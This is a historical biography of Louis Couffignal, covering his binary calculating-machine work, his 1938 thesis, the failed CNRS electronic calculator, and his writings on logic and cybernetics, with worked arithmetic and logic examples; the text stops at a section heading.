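# Louis Couffignal (1902–1966), French designer of calculating machines and cybernetician

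## From mathematics teacher to theorist of calculating machines, 1902–1938

Louis Couffignal (1902–1966) was a French mathematician and teacher who designed calculating machines and later wrote on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He wrote a doctoral thesis on calculating machines in 1938, then led the main state-funded attempt to build an electronic calculator in France, but never finished it. In 1951 he organised an international conference in Paris on calculating machines and human thought. His best-known books are *Les machines à penser* ("Thinking machines", 1952) and *La cybernétique* (1963), as dated by Monoskop's *Louis Couffignal*.

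Couffignal's reputation is disputed, mostly because of the unfinished calculator. In 1988 Girolamo Ramunni, a historian at the CNRS (the French national centre for scientific research, which paid for the machine), gave a paper whose title called Couffignal a pioneer of computing in France and added a question mark. According to the summary in the *Actes de colloque* entry of PATSTEC, the French inventory of scientific heritage, Ramunni wanted to explain how such a respected scientist had helped lead his institute into a strategic dead end. Part of the explanation is that Couffignal formed his ideas about calculation in the 1930s, on machines made of wheels and relays.

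### The teacher and his patron

Couffignal came from Monflanquin, in Lot-et-Garonne in south-western France. He taught first in schools in the south-west of Brittany, then at the naval engineering school in Brest, and finally at the Lycée Buffon in Paris. He cannot have moved to Paris before the middle of 1936, since a visiting card he sent out with an offprint of a paper from that June still describes him as professor of analysis and mechanics at Brest. Mouyssinat reproduces the card in *Neper et le calcul binaire* (2015).

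Couffignal had thought of writing a thesis on symbolic logic, which treats reasoning as a kind of algebra. Conversations with the mathematician Maurice d'Ocagne turned him towards machines, though he returned to logic in 1938 in a short note on a logic machine. Calculating machines were also a topical subject for a teacher, since writers in the French scientific journals were arguing about whether schools should have them, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Louis Couffignal*, a profile drawn from a 1989 article by Ramunni.

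D'Ocagne (1862–1938) was a useful man to know. He taught at the École Polytechnique and had made his name with nomography, drawing charts from which engineers can read the result of a formula. His survey of calculating methods, *Le calcul simplifié*, went through three editions between 1893 and 1928. After his election to the Académie des Sciences in 1922, he reported to it on everything concerning calculation, and inventors sent him their projects. Mouyssinat describes something close to a private intelligence service, with Lucien Malassis, a surveyor who owned a famous collection of calculating machines, and Jean Vézès, an engineer at the office-machine maker Burroughs, as its experts. In January 1924, d'Ocagne presided over a contest between calculating machines and the mental calculator Jacques Inaudi.

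Couffignal's first book, *Les machines à calculer, leurs principes, leur évolution*, came out in 1933 with a preface by d'Ocagne. It has 86 pages and 27 figures and takes a historical approach, according to the bookseller's description of it on Livre Rare Book. The same description dates Couffignal's first idea of designing his own machine to 1933.

### What a desk machine did, and what its operator did

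The ordinary calculating machine of the period held each decimal digit as the position of a toothed wheel. Whipple and Ludgate explained in *Calculating Machines* (1914) that in the simplest arrangement the wheels are always in gear, as in a clock. A full turn of the units wheel then moves the tens wheel on by one place.

To multiply, the machine added repeatedly. It had three sets of dials: a setting register for the number to be added, an accumulator for the running total, and a counter for the number of additions. If the counter and accumulator start at zero, then at every moment

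counter × setting = accumulator.

Guyot (2013), in *Arithmétique mécanique*, illustrates the rule with 123 × 137 = 16,851. The operator sets 137 and turns the crank three times, which puts 411 in the accumulator. The operator then shifts the carriage, which holds the accumulator and the counter, one place to the right. Each turn now equals ten additions, so two turns add 2,740. After another shift, a single turn adds 13,700. Six turns have replaced 123 additions, and the counter shows 123. To divide, the operator reverses the process, starting with 16,851 in the accumulator, subtracting 137 as many times as it will go in each position, and reading the quotient off the counter. Guyot notes that makers automated division before multiplication. In division, one subtraction too many takes the accumulator below zero, which signals when to stop.

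Some machines could do more than this. Léon Bollée, at eighteen, had built one that multiplied directly, using a multiplication table built into its metal parts, and won a gold medal with it at the 1889 Paris exhibition. Accounting machines kept totals in several columns. Tabulators, which read numbers from holes punched in cards, could print from 1920, and from 1928 they could also subtract directly.

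None of these machines carried out a whole calculation. Somebody had to decide which operation came next, look up sines or logarithms in a printed table, and copy intermediate results from one machine's dials to another's keyboard. A clerk was still transferring the numbers and directing the order of operations in 1939, when Couffignal arranged a contract to automate both jobs. It called for a link between an accounting machine and a desk calculator, so that a number produced on either would pass to the keyboard of the other, and for a perforated tape to control the sequence.

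### Binary numeration

All the machines described so far are digital, meaning that they calculate with separate digits. An analogue machine represents a quantity by a continuous physical magnitude, such as a length on a slide rule or a voltage in a circuit, and its accuracy depends on how precisely someone can make and measure that magnitude. Whipple and Ludgate had already separated "purely arithmetical machines" from slide rules and mechanical integrators on much the same basis, though they did not use the modern terms.

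A digital machine does not have to count in tens. Binary numeration writes numbers with only the digits 0 and 1, and the places, from right to left, are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Thirteen is 8 + 4 + 1, or 1101. Six is 4 + 2, or 110. Their sum looks like this:

| Value of the place | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry from the right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
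| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the fours column, 1 + 1 makes two, so the adder writes 0 and carries 1. Adding that carry to the 1 in the eights column makes two again, so the adder writes 0 and carries 1 into the sixteens. The result is 10011, or 16 + 2 + 1 = 19.

Binary appeals to designers because a part with two stable states can hold any binary digit. A relay (a switch worked by an electromagnet) is open or closed, whereas a decimal wheel must stop reliably at ten positions. Binary arithmetic is also simpler. A decimal adder must handle a hundred pairs of digits and a binary one only four, and multiplying by a binary digit means either copying the number or leaving it out. Designers of electronic computers in the late 1940s moved to binary largely because their circuits worked better with two stable states than with ten.

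Binary has drawbacks, mainly for the user. Its numbers are long, and a ten-digit decimal number can need 34 binary places. People also write in decimal, so a machine needs extra mechanism to convert numbers on the way in and again on the way out. To convert 13 by hand, one halves it repeatedly, notes the remainders (6 remainder 1, 3 remainder 0, 1 remainder 1, 0 remainder 1), and reads them in reverse order as 1101. When the statistical laboratory of the Institut Poincaré in Paris ordered a binary calculating device in 1938, the specification consisted of one adder and two converters, according to the IEEE Computer Society profile. This design makes sense for a calculation with hundreds of steps, where only the first and last numbers have to be in decimal, but not for a single sum at a shop counter.

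### Who proposed the binary machine first?

The engineer Raymond Valtat, a former pupil of d'Ocagne's at the École Polytechnique, took out several patents on binary calculating machines from 1931. His Swiss patent, filed on 6 September 1932, starts from an ordinary machine with a decimal keyboard. Parts that Valtat named "codifiers" convert the keyed numbers to binary, the machine calculates in binary, and "translators" convert the result back to decimal.

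D'Ocagne presented Valtat's account of the machine to the Académie in 1936 and added his own observations. Malassis had pointed out to him that in 1617 John Napier, the inventor of logarithms, had described a way of multiplying on a chessboard whose squares stand for powers of two. D'Ocagne judged that Valtat's machine rested on the same principle. Leibniz had also sketched a binary calculator in the seventeenth century, in a manuscript he never published.

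Couffignal answered quickly with his own note on binary numeration in calculating machines and "nomomechanical" instruments. According to the bookseller's listing Biblio's *Calcul Mecanique*, it is on pages 1970 to 1972 of the volume that has Valtat's note on pages 1745 to 1748. Page 1970 belongs to the session of 15 June. Mouyssinat says that Couffignal had until then kept this work confidential. He sent Malassis an offprint with the visiting card already mentioned. The carefully worded card describes the paper as a summary of work in which he had "met with" the ideas of Napier that Malassis had recently brought to light, and it does not mention Valtat.

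Judging by the dated documents, Valtat was about five years ahead of Couffignal. JF Ptak Science Books (2017) dates Valtat's patent to 1932 and Couffignal's to 1936. Couffignal may well have reached the idea independently, since a patent and a paper in the same year suggest some earlier work, but no dated document supports a claim that he was first. Ramunni's remark that Couffignal made a practice of claiming to have had an idea earlier, without giving details, also weakens his case. He must have known of Valtat's work by the time he finished his thesis, because he had responded to Valtat's note within weeks, but Mouyssinat observes that the thesis bibliography omits Valtat's work.

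Couffignal obtained the patent in France, Belgium and the United States under the broad title *Apparatus calling for a material representation of numbers*. Google's patent database lists 87 later patents that cite the American version, including wartime filings from Bell Telephone Laboratories and RCA. A post-war bibliography reproduced by JF Ptak Science Books (2015) also lists the patent, alongside papers on the American electronic calculator ENIAC. These citations show that engineers or patent examiners had the document in their files, but they are weak evidence that anyone built on it.

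### The thesis of 1938

Couffignal's thesis, *Sur l'analyse mécanique* ("On mechanical analysis"), set out a theory and applied it to calculating machines and the computations of celestial mechanics. French doctoral candidates also submitted a second, minor thesis, and Couffignal's was on the colouring of maps. Mouyssinat, who reproduces the cover, dates the defence to 10 January 1938. The IEEE Computer Society says the thesis was submitted in March, but the cover is better evidence. Nobody had previously offered the theory of calculating machines as a subject for a mathematics doctorate at the University of Paris. D'Ocagne, who died in September 1938, welcomed the thesis as the start of a line of research promising "consequences with a breadth of scope one could not yet assess".

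Sources disagree about who supervised his thesis. Ramunni names d'Ocagne, some reference works name only the astronomer Ernest Esclangon, and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Louis Couffignal* lists both. D'Ocagne did not sit on the jury, so the most likely reading is that he guided the work and Esclangon, whose field matched the application to astronomy, sponsored it formally. None of these sources quotes a document that settles the question.

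Couffignal gave the name "mechanical analysis" to a theory that describes machines by the functions their parts perform. On page 61, in a passage Mouyssinat quotes, he applies it to a machine "of the first type", assembled from known mechanisms such as toothed number wheels. He thinks this is the most complete machine that anyone could build, and not merely conceive, from such parts. He finds, however, that it cannot perform three functions with the generality that the calculations of celestial mechanics require.

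The first is comparison, which signals to a machine's control mechanism which of two numbers is larger. Another is what he calls mechanical tables, which let the machine supply values that a human computer would look up. The last is "perfect pre-control" (*précontrôle parfait*). *Contrôle* in French usually means checking, and the phrase suggests a guard against errors before they enter the calculation. Because wheels cannot provide all this, Couffignal turns to mechanisms that work on a different principle and represent numbers in binary.

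Astronomy was a severe test for calculating machines. To predict a planet's position in the 1930s, a human computer added up long series of terms, each with a sine or cosine to look up, multiply and carry forward. A machine that only added quickly left most of this work to the person.

The order of Couffignal's argument gives him a better claim to originality than its conclusion, the use of binary. Valtat began with an ordinary calculator and improved its inner arithmetic, while Couffignal began with a kind of calculation, listed what a machine would have to do to complete it, and changed the number system when the existing parts fell short.

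It is less clear whether he was right about wheels. In the nineteenth century Charles Babbage had designed a general calculating machine, the Analytical Engine, whose next step could depend on a result. Its design relied entirely on decimal wheels. But Babbage never completed it, and Couffignal had limited his claim to machines that could be built. The claim is reasonable as an engineering judgement, but it does not prove that such functions require binary, and ENIAC, a few years later, did its electronic arithmetic in decimal.

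English readers know this part of Couffignal's work mainly through British computer scientist Brian Randell's anthology *The Origins of Digital Computers*, which includes the chapter on the scheme for a celestial-mechanics machine.

### Mechanical analysis and mechanology

Like Couffignal, the French architect and engineer Jacques Lafitte wanted a general science of machines. In *Réflexions sur la science des machines* (1932), he proposed a discipline named "mechanology". Lafitte defined machines as organised bodies built by man, which included even rafts and columns. He studied them somewhat as a naturalist studies species, and sorted them into three classes. Passive machines, such as columns, only withstand the forces on them. Active machines, such as tools, transmit or transform energy from outside. Reflective machines, such as self-steering torpedoes, also adjust their own working to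 changes around them. He thought that machines formed lineages, and that a science of machines should explain how each type arose.

In *L'impossible constitution d'une théorie générale des machines* (2009), the historian Ronan Le Roux compares the two projects with an algebraic theory of machines that the mathematician Jacques Riguet developed in the early 1950s. Le Roux traces Lafitte's inspiration to biological evolution and sees Couffignal's mechanical analysis as a forerunner of functional analysis in the engineering sense, which means describing a system by what each part must do before choosing the part.

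Page 61 of the thesis supports this reading, but it also shows how much the two men differed. Lafitte classified machines by their internal organisation and deliberately left aside the purposes of their makers and users, whereas Couffignal's analysis starts from a purpose. Lafitte also excluded imaginary machines from his science, while Couffignal's thesis was heading towards a machine that nobody had built. Lafitte's classes are of little use for Couffignal's problem. A list of functions immediately distinguishes a hand-cranked adding machine from Bollée's direct multiplier, but Lafitte's scheme would presumably class both as active, along with a hammer.

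Neither theory gave rise to a school in the 1930s. The philosopher Gilbert Simondon, whose 1958 book on technical objects has much in common with Lafitte's, first heard of Lafitte in 1968, according to *The “mécanologie”*, a history of the idea. Le Roux claims only that Couffignal anticipated functional analysis, not that later engineers learned it from him. Lafitte, Couffignal and Riguet later belonged to the same discussion group, the Cercle d'études cybernétiques, and by then they had cybernetics as a common point of reference.

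## The calculator that was never finished, 1938–1960

When Couffignal completed his doctorate in early 1938, he had a scheme for a binary machine but neither a laboratory nor the money to build it. Within two years he had a laboratory and a first contract, largely because France was preparing for war.

### Through the committees

Couffignal had hoped for a professorship at the Conservatoire National des Arts et Métiers (CNAM), a Paris engineering school, but the Académie des Sciences ranked another candidate above him. After the Munich agreement of September 1938, the government began organising its scientists through a new body for applied research, which became the CNRS a year later. Its director, Henri Laugier, asked leading figures to report on the state of their fields and assigned Couffignal the applications of mathematics. The IEEE Computer Society treats this report as the start of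 his administrative career. He became secretary of the specialist committees, secretary general of the committee on inventions, and director of a laboratory for calculation and mechanics at the Institut Poincaré.

He continued to rise under the German occupation. For a time the Vichy government's attitude threatened the survival of the CNRS. Couffignal worked with its new director and advised him to disband the inventions committee, which had failed, he thought, because the military ministries opposed it and the previous management boycotted it. When a committee on inventions and patents took its place, he became secretary general of that too. He was also an inspector general of technical education, and he wrote a history of the calculating machine that won a prize from the Académie.

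### Two small contracts become one

The company Outillage R.B.V. held two orders for calculating equipment when the war began. One was for the binary adder with two converters, for which the statistical laboratory of Émile Borel and Maurice Fréchet had a grant of 100,000 francs. Couffignal's order, worth 80,000 francs, was for the link between a Sanders accounting machine and a Monroe desk calculator. In December 1939 General Desmazières, who had just taken charge of artillery tables, suggested that Couffignal turn his laboratory into a centre for artillery calculations and equip it with a powerful machine.

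The German advance scattered some of the company's equipment, and the occupying forces seized more. R.B.V. also lost its board, most of whose members were Jewish, and did not have a new one until early 1942. The new managers could not get a Monroe. Their talks with Couffignal led to a different plan, to put both sums, 180,000 francs in all, into a single accounting machine of the Sanders type with an added "calculating mechanism" that worked in binary. This was closer to Valtat's patent, in which a decimal machine calculates internally in binary, than to the celestial-mechanics machine of Couffignal's thesis.

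Fréchet had to give up his grant for this. He hesitated, then agreed on condition that his laboratory controlled the machine for two-thirds of its working time and that someone kept strict accounts of the hours. R.B.V. seems never to have delivered the machine, since by the end of the war Couffignal was looking for another way to build one.

### The Institut Blaise Pascal and the American visit

In the autumn of 1944 Couffignal's colleagues on the mechanics and applied mathematics committee discussed a foundation to do research for nationalised industries such as the railways. They soon decided that computing services should be at its core, and asked him to survey the numerical tables available in France. He also kept in touch with a scientific mission that was bringing calculating machines back from Germany. Once laboratories heard of the mission, they asked the CNRS for more machines, and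 even slide rules, than it could supply.

These plans led to the Institut Blaise Pascal, the computing institute of the CNRS. According to *Naissance de l'intelligence artificielle* (Mouyssinat, 2019), it began in 1946 on the initiative of Joseph Pérès, a professor of mechanics. Lucien Malavard ran its analogue laboratory and Couffignal its digital one. *The Institut Blaise-Pascal (1946-1969) from Couffignal's Machine to Artificial Intelligence* (Mounier-Kuhn, 1989) calls it the first French laboratory devoted to electronic computers. At first, though, the digital side had only desk calculators confiscated from the Germans, according to *Thinking about Machines and Thinking* (Brock, 2021).

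Couffignal went to the United States the same year. In Philadelphia he studied ENIAC, which had just gone into service. He saw Howard Aiken's electromechanical machines at Harvard, and at Princeton he learned of John von Neumann's plans for a stored-program computer. Such a machine keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so that one arithmetic unit can carry out any sequence of operations. He also met the mathematician Norbert Wiener. After the trip, he was probably among the best-informed people in France about American computing.

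In 1947 he and the physicist Léon Brillouin held a small conference on large computers in Paris, where Brillouin summarised the American work. History of Information's *Couffignal Decides against Building a Stored-Program Computer in France* dates his choice of a design without a stored program to that year. On 6 May Pérès proposed to the CNRS board a contract for Logabax, a French maker of accounting machines, to design and build a universal computing machine.

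### A machine with many units and little memory

The large machine was to be electronic, with valves (vacuum tubes) in place of relays. It would have several complex calculating units working in parallel, very little memory for data, and no stored program. Couffignal thought that organising a calculation was, in a phrase Brock quotes, "essentially the same" as organising a factory assembly line.

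The older model for this was the computing office, which before the war split a long calculation into steps and gave each step to a person with a desk machine. Sheets of figures passed from desk to desk. Throughout his career, Couffignal wanted to reorganise such offices on scientific lines. He expected one of his machine's first jobs to be the accounts of the postal cheque service, where the same short calculation was repeated many times with new figures.

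A square root shows how his approach differs from von Neumann's. (The example is an illustration, not Couffignal's circuit.) To find the square root of 2, start with a guess, divide 2 by it, and take the average of the guess and the quotient as the next guess:

new guess = (guess + 2 ÷ guess) ÷ 2.

| Round | Guess | 2 ÷ guess | New guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.3333 | 1.4167 |
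| 3 | 1.4167 | 1.4118 | 1.4142 |

A stored-program computer does all of this with one arithmetic unit. Its memory holds the number 2, the current guess, the latest quotient and a short list of instructions: divide, add, halve, replace the old guess with the result, and repeat. Three rounds take nine arithmetic operations, one after another. For more accuracy, the user can have the machine run a fourth round, which gives eleven correct decimal places. To find a sine instead, the user loads different instructions.

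A chain of units does the same work with three stations, each with its own divider, adder and halver. The first station receives 2 and 1, and passes on 2 and 1.5. The second turns 1.5 into 1.4167, and the third turns that into 1.4142. The chain needs to store only the numbers each station is working on, and the wiring replaces the instructions. If the parts are equally fast, the first answer arrives no sooner than before. But as soon as the first station passes on its result, it can start on the square root of 3. With a steady supply of numbers, the chain delivers three roots in the time the single unit needs for one.

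In return, the builder has to make three dividers instead of one. Adding a fourth round requires a fourth station, and calculating a sine requires different connections or different units.

### Why he distrusted large memories

Couffignal's thesis had presented the history of calculating machines as an evolution in which power grew with complexity. The American plans combined simple arithmetic with a large memory, and by that standard they were a step backwards.

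His preference made sense for slow machines. The Z4, a relay computer by the German engineer Konrad Zuse that was in use in Zurich, took 2.5 seconds to multiply two numbers, according to the abstracts in CNRS's *Les machines à calculer et la pensée humaine* (1951). Nine operations at that speed take more than twenty seconds, so extra units would help a scientist with thousands of roots to find. The computer that the British firm Ferranti had just built for Manchester multiplied two 40-digit binary numbers in under four milliseconds. At four milliseconds each, the nine operations take 36 milliseconds, and a second and third divider hardly seem worth adding.

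Electronic speed also makes memory more necessary. An arithmetic unit that finishes in milliseconds will stand idle unless its next numbers and instructions arrive equally fast, and neither a clerk nor a paper tape can supply them at that rate. A chain avoids this problem only for the calculation its builders wired it to do. Large problems also need more storage. Eduard Stiefel's group in Zurich used the Z4 to calculate the stresses in a dam, which meant solving 139 linear equations. A system of that size has up to 19,321 coefficients, although many may be zero, and the Z4 could store 64 numbers. The group had to work through the equations in blocks of sixteen, and more dividers would not have helped much with the lack of storage.

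The clearest counterexample to the evolutionary argument was running in Manchester by June 1948. Freddie Williams and Tom Kilburn had built a tiny trial computer whose only arithmetic operation was subtraction. Its memory held 32 words of 32 binary digits. Because the program was stored in this memory, the machine could also multiply, divide and find factors. Its instructions handled the complexity that Couffignal wanted to build into separate units, and they could be changed with almost no effort.

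Couffignal's mistake was less his initial doubt about large, fast memory than his refusal to reconsider it. In 1947 nobody could be sure that such a memory would work. Williams and Kilburn began their research on storing digits as electric charge on the screen of a cathode-ray tube only that January. By June 1949, when Couffignal described his machine at a conference in Cambridge, the doubt was much harder to defend. Manchester had a second, larger computer in service that month, and Cambridge had its own stored-program machine, EDSAC.

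The IEEE Computer Society profile points to gaps in Couffignal's mathematics and notes that he never mentioned Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which described an abstract machine able to carry out any computation. The omission explains little, since Mouyssinat says that Zuse and many other scientists did not know Turing's work either. Many builders instead used von Neumann's report on the planned American computer EDVAC, which does not cite Turing, as Carpenter (2018) points out in *A Meeting that Missed its Mark*. Couffignal had heard about von Neumann's ideas at Princeton. Ramunni (1989), in *Louis Couffignal, 1902-1966*, concludes that he knew the American and British projects and wanted his own to be profoundly different. Carpenter doubts that he fully understood what a stored program made possible. Both may be right, since Couffignal could have known about stored programs and underrated them.

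Grossetti and Mounier-Kuhn (1995), in *Les débuts de l'informatique dans les universités*, remark that Couffignal's rejection of strictly sequential working in some ways anticipated the parallel computers of the 1990s. The resemblance is real, but those computers combined parallel units with large memories and stored programs, which he wanted the units to replace.

### What the pilot machine could do

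Logabax first built a small electronic calculator as a trial for the large one. Couffignal and Pierre Angelle, a Logabax engineer, presented it on 8 January 1951 at the international conference that Couffignal had organised in Paris. The trial machine had taken nearly four years. According to Brock, it cost millions of francs and could compute square roots and sines.

According to PATSTEC's entry, however, a prototype from the institute, which the CNAM had restored by 2014, never worked correctly. This is probably the pilot machine. If so, the two statements are still compatible, because a machine can extract a root in front of visitors and be too unreliable for daily work. None of the published accounts mentions anyone solving a scientific problem on it.

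Other machines described at the conference were already in use. The Z4 had been running ten hours a day since August 1950. The Pilot ACE, a trial computer at the British National Physical Laboratory, had about 800 valves and a memory of 8,000 binary digits, and its builders had used it for a series of calculations. The computing staff at the Institut Blaise Pascal continued to serve scientists with the methods of the 1920s and 1930s.

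### Bankruptcy, a British computer and the loss of his post

Logabax went bankrupt in 1952 after starting on the large machine, and nobody took over the work. In 1955 the institute bought an Elliott 402 from Britain, a conventional stored-program computer of the kind Couffignal had argued against for eight years. It used valves and had a magnetic drum for its memory.

The date of his departure is uncertain. According to the IEEE Computer Society, the director of the CNRS abolished his post in 1957. Grossetti and Mounier-Kuhn also say that he had to leave that year, while Brock writes that the CNRS fired him in 1959. Some sources give 1960. The best choice is 1957 because it is tied to a specific administrative decision, although both accounts that give it draw on Ramunni and so are not fully independent. The later dates may refer to his actual departure or to the arrival of his successor,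 René de Possel, a mathematician whom the CNRS had brought from Algiers and who received a Paris chair in numerical analysis in 1959.

### Did he delay French computing?

Ramunni criticizes the CNRS for making everyone wait for Couffignal's machine as demand for computers grew. When the machine failed, scientists turned to commercial products, many of them foreign. By then France had lost years it could have spent training people. History of Information more bluntly blames the 1947 decision for France's lag behind Britain and the United States. It notes that the CNRS had no stored-program computer until 1955, and that no French manufacturer produced one until 1956.

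The charge is largely fair for academic Paris. Under a rule dating from 1942, the Institut Poincaré left heavy computing equipment to the CNRS, so the university had no project of its own to fall back on. Grossetti and Mounier-Kuhn add that most of the Parisians who had tried and failed to build machines then went into industry or changed subject, rather than moving into programming or numerical analysis. No teaching or research developed around the Elliott 402.

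But others awarded Couffignal the contract. The IEEE Computer Society profile says that they relied more on his reputation than on any rational assessment of the project, and that nobody checked progress regularly enough to stop it in time. Pérès, who proposed the contract, had praised him in print in 1947 as highly as Brillouin, which PATSTEC finds hard to understand. Fréchet had demanded an hour-by-hour account in return for 100,000 francs, but the CNRS seems to have asked for nothing similar when it spent millions. Couffignal's years as secretary to its committees may have made colleagues slow to question him, though this is a guess.

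The bankruptcy of Logabax ended the project, but it is a weaker excuse because the project was already far behind. In the time Logabax took to produce a calculator for roots and sines, the Manchester group went from its first memory experiments to three working computers and a design for Ferranti to manufacture. The loss of Logabax was probably fatal because the laboratory had so little electronic expertise of its own. The CNRS attendance list for the 1951 conference includes human computers, research assistants and a draughtsman from the institute, but nobody listed as an engineer. The ACE team at the National Physical Laboratory had four mathematicians and nine electronic engineers, with help from the English Electric Company.

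France did have electronic expertise, and the Compagnie des Machines Bull, a maker of punched-card equipment, developed its own without waiting for the CNRS. It set up an electronics team in 1948 and sent two of its engineers to the United States. According to Leclerc (1990), in *Gamma 3 et Gamma E.T. de Bull*, the company showed an electronic calculator, the Gamma 2, in 1951 and sold more than 1,200 of the commercial version, the Gamma 3, in the ten years from 1952. The Gamma 3 began as a calculator to attach to a tabulator, not as a stored-program computer.

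By the time of the conference, François-Henri Raymond's firm, the Société d'Électronique et d'Automatisme (SEA), was working on a von Neumann-type computer. According to Carpenter, who cites a personal communication with Mounier-Kuhn, Couffignal asked Raymond to speak there only about analogue machines. The programme does list Raymond with an analogue device, an electronic differential analyser. This counts against Couffignal more than the failure of his own machine, because it kept an audience that included much of France's scientific establishment from hearing about a French alternative, although it did not stop SEA from building computers.

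Couffignal's influence is harder to find outside Paris. In Grenoble, the mathematician Jean Kuntzmann taught numerical methods on desk machines from 1948, added an SEA analogue calculator in 1952, and obtained money for a Bull computer in 1957. Émile Durand's group in Toulouse turned to IBM for a computer the same year. Both cities had engineering schools that needed applied mathematics, and the groups there moved quickly once manufacturers offered computers. Grossetti and Mounier-Kuhn also observe that no French university started a project to build a computer in the pioneering years, unlike universities in other industrial countries. Couffignal headed only one CNRS laboratory, so he cannot be the whole reason for this.

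The subject's low standing was part of the reason. Pure mathematicians dominated Paris and ranked numerical analysis last among the branches of their discipline. When de Possel founded an institute to train programmers in 1962, the university would not house it, so the CNRS put it in a disused factory until 1968. Baron and Mounier-Kuhn (1990), in *Computer Science at the CNRS and in French Universities*, describe obstacles to official recognition that lasted at least until the mid-1970s. The CNRS did not set up a separate committee to assess the field until 1976, nearly twenty years after it abolished Couffignal's post.

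## Machines, logic and the brain, 1938–1952

In a short note of 1938, Couffignal claimed to have designed a machine for proving theorems in logic, according to the IEEE Computer Society. In 1942 he lectured at the celebrations for the 300th anniversary of Blaise Pascal's calculating machine. In the second part of the lecture, he turned from the calculating machine to the "reasoning machine" (*machine à raisonner*), his term for a machine that carries out logical deductions as a calculator carries out sums.

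### Checking a deduction by machine

The simplest deductions belong to propositional logic, which treats whole statements as units that are either true or false. For example, the argument "if it is raining, the street is wet; it is raining; so the street is wet" has the form "if p then q; p; so q". The argument is valid if there is no case in which both premises are true and the conclusion is false. With two statements, there are only four cases to check.

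| p | q | If p then q | Both premises true? | Conclusion q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes | true |
| true | false | false | no | false |
| false | true | true | no | true |
| false | false | true | no | false |

Both premises are true only in the first row, and there q is true as well, so the argument is valid.

A machine can do this with two switches, one for p and one for q, and a lamp wired to light only when the premises are true and the conclusion is false. It runs through all four settings, and the lamp stays dark. If someone rewires it for the faulty argument "if p then q; q; so p", the lamp lights at the third setting, where the street is wet but it is not raining.

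The wiring needs only a few kinds of parts. Albert Uttley, a British researcher who spoke at Couffignal's 1951 conference, pointed out in his abstract that every comparison of this sort can be built from AND and NOT. For example, "if p then q" means "not (p and not q)". Two switches in series make an AND, because current flows only when both are closed. A relay that breaks a circuit when it receives current makes a NOT.

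By 1938 such machines had existed for decades. In 1870 the economist William Stanley Jevons showed the Royal Society a "logical piano" that made deductions automatically. Their weakness is that each additional statement doubles the number of rows, so ten statements need 1,024 rows and twenty need more than a million. But they always reach the correct answer.

### Did he ignore Gödel and Turing?

Ramunni complains that Couffignal ignored Turing's 1936 paper and, according to the IEEE Computer Society, that he seems never to have considered the consequences of Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem. If Couffignal's claims had covered only propositional logic, the complaint would not apply, because neither result limits truth tables.

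According to Mouyssinat, Couffignal went further when he presented his reasoning machine, saying that "la logique toute entière est mécanisable" (the whole of logic can be mechanised). Mouyssinat does not date the remark, though the 1942 lecture is a likely occasion. Couffignal based the claim on the work of Jacques Herbrand, a French logician who had died in a mountain accident in 1931, aged 23. Couffignal would hardly have needed Herbrand's main theorem for truth tables, since it concerns predicate logic, which covers the internal structure of statements and words such as "every" and "some".

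The theorem supports much of the claim. Suppose that every human is mortal and that Socrates is human. To prove that Socrates is mortal, a machine can put his name into the general premise, which gives "if Socrates is human, Socrates is mortal". With p for "Socrates is human" and q for "Socrates is mortal", the same four-row table can check the deduction. Herbrand showed that for every valid deduction in predicate logic, some finite number of substitutions produces a problem that a truth table can settle. A machine that tries larger and larger sets of substitutions will therefore eventually find a proof, if there is one.

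When there is no proof, the machine may go on substituting names forever. If the premises contain an expression such as "the father of", it can always form another name: Socrates, the father of Socrates, the father of the father of Socrates, and so on. An observer cannot tell whether the next step would complete a proof. In 1936 Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every argument in predicate logic, whether it is valid.

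So Couffignal's sentence is true if it means that a machine can eventually prove whatever follows from given premises, but false if it means that a machine can always determine whether something follows. The 1938 claim to have a machine for "proving theorems" is compatible with the true reading. But Ramunni is right that anyone who declared the whole of logic mechanisable in the 1940s should have mentioned the limit.

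The part of the complaint that concerns Gödel is weaker. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a machine could list, leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor refutable. That would matter to somebody who promised to mechanise all of mathematics, but a machine can still draw conclusions from premises.

Couffignal's ignorance was also common among French mathematicians. Logic had almost disappeared from French mathematics after Herbrand's death, and the influential Bourbaki group had no interest in it. He had less excuse after January 1951, when a speaker at his own conference described Turing's paper and said it had helped persuade J. R. Womersley of the National Physical Laboratory to start the ACE computer project.

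### Lapicque and Wiener

Before he applied machines to biology, Couffignal wrote in his thesis that a full account of calculating machines would need "the analogues of comparative anatomy and physiology". During the German occupation he met often with the physiologist Louis Lapicque, who was famous for a model of the nerve cell in which electric charge builds up until it reaches a threshold and the cell fires. The Gestapo imprisoned Lapicque for helping the resistance, and he wrote *La machine nerveuse* (1943) in prison. According to Brock, the book compares the regular structure of the cerebellum, a part of the brain, with artificial machines, and suggests that calculating machines or telephone relays could help to explain some of its processes.

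The threshold in Lapicque's model understandably appealed to a designer of binary machines, since a nerve cell either fires or does not, much as a relay is open or closed. But the comparison with relays omits the model's gradual build-up of charge, which is closer to the way an analogue machine works.

Wiener was thinking along similar lines in America. Couffignal visited him at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1946, and Wiener met Couffignal and Lapicque in Paris the next year. According to Triclot's *La machine à gouverner* (2010), Wiener had come to France in the spring of 1947 for a mathematics congress in Nancy, and while he was there the Paris publisher Enrique Freymann persuaded him to write a general book. Wiener wrote *Cybernetics* in Mexico that summer, and it came out in France and the United States in October 1948.

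Brock thinks Wiener found a kindred spirit in Couffignal. This is plausible, but neither Brock nor Triclot reports what the two men discussed. There is no good reason to credit Couffignal with a share in Wiener's theory. Wiener had developed its main concepts during the war, while working on a device to predict the paths of aircraft, and the Americans Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had published their logical theory of nerve networks in 1943.

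### The Paris conference

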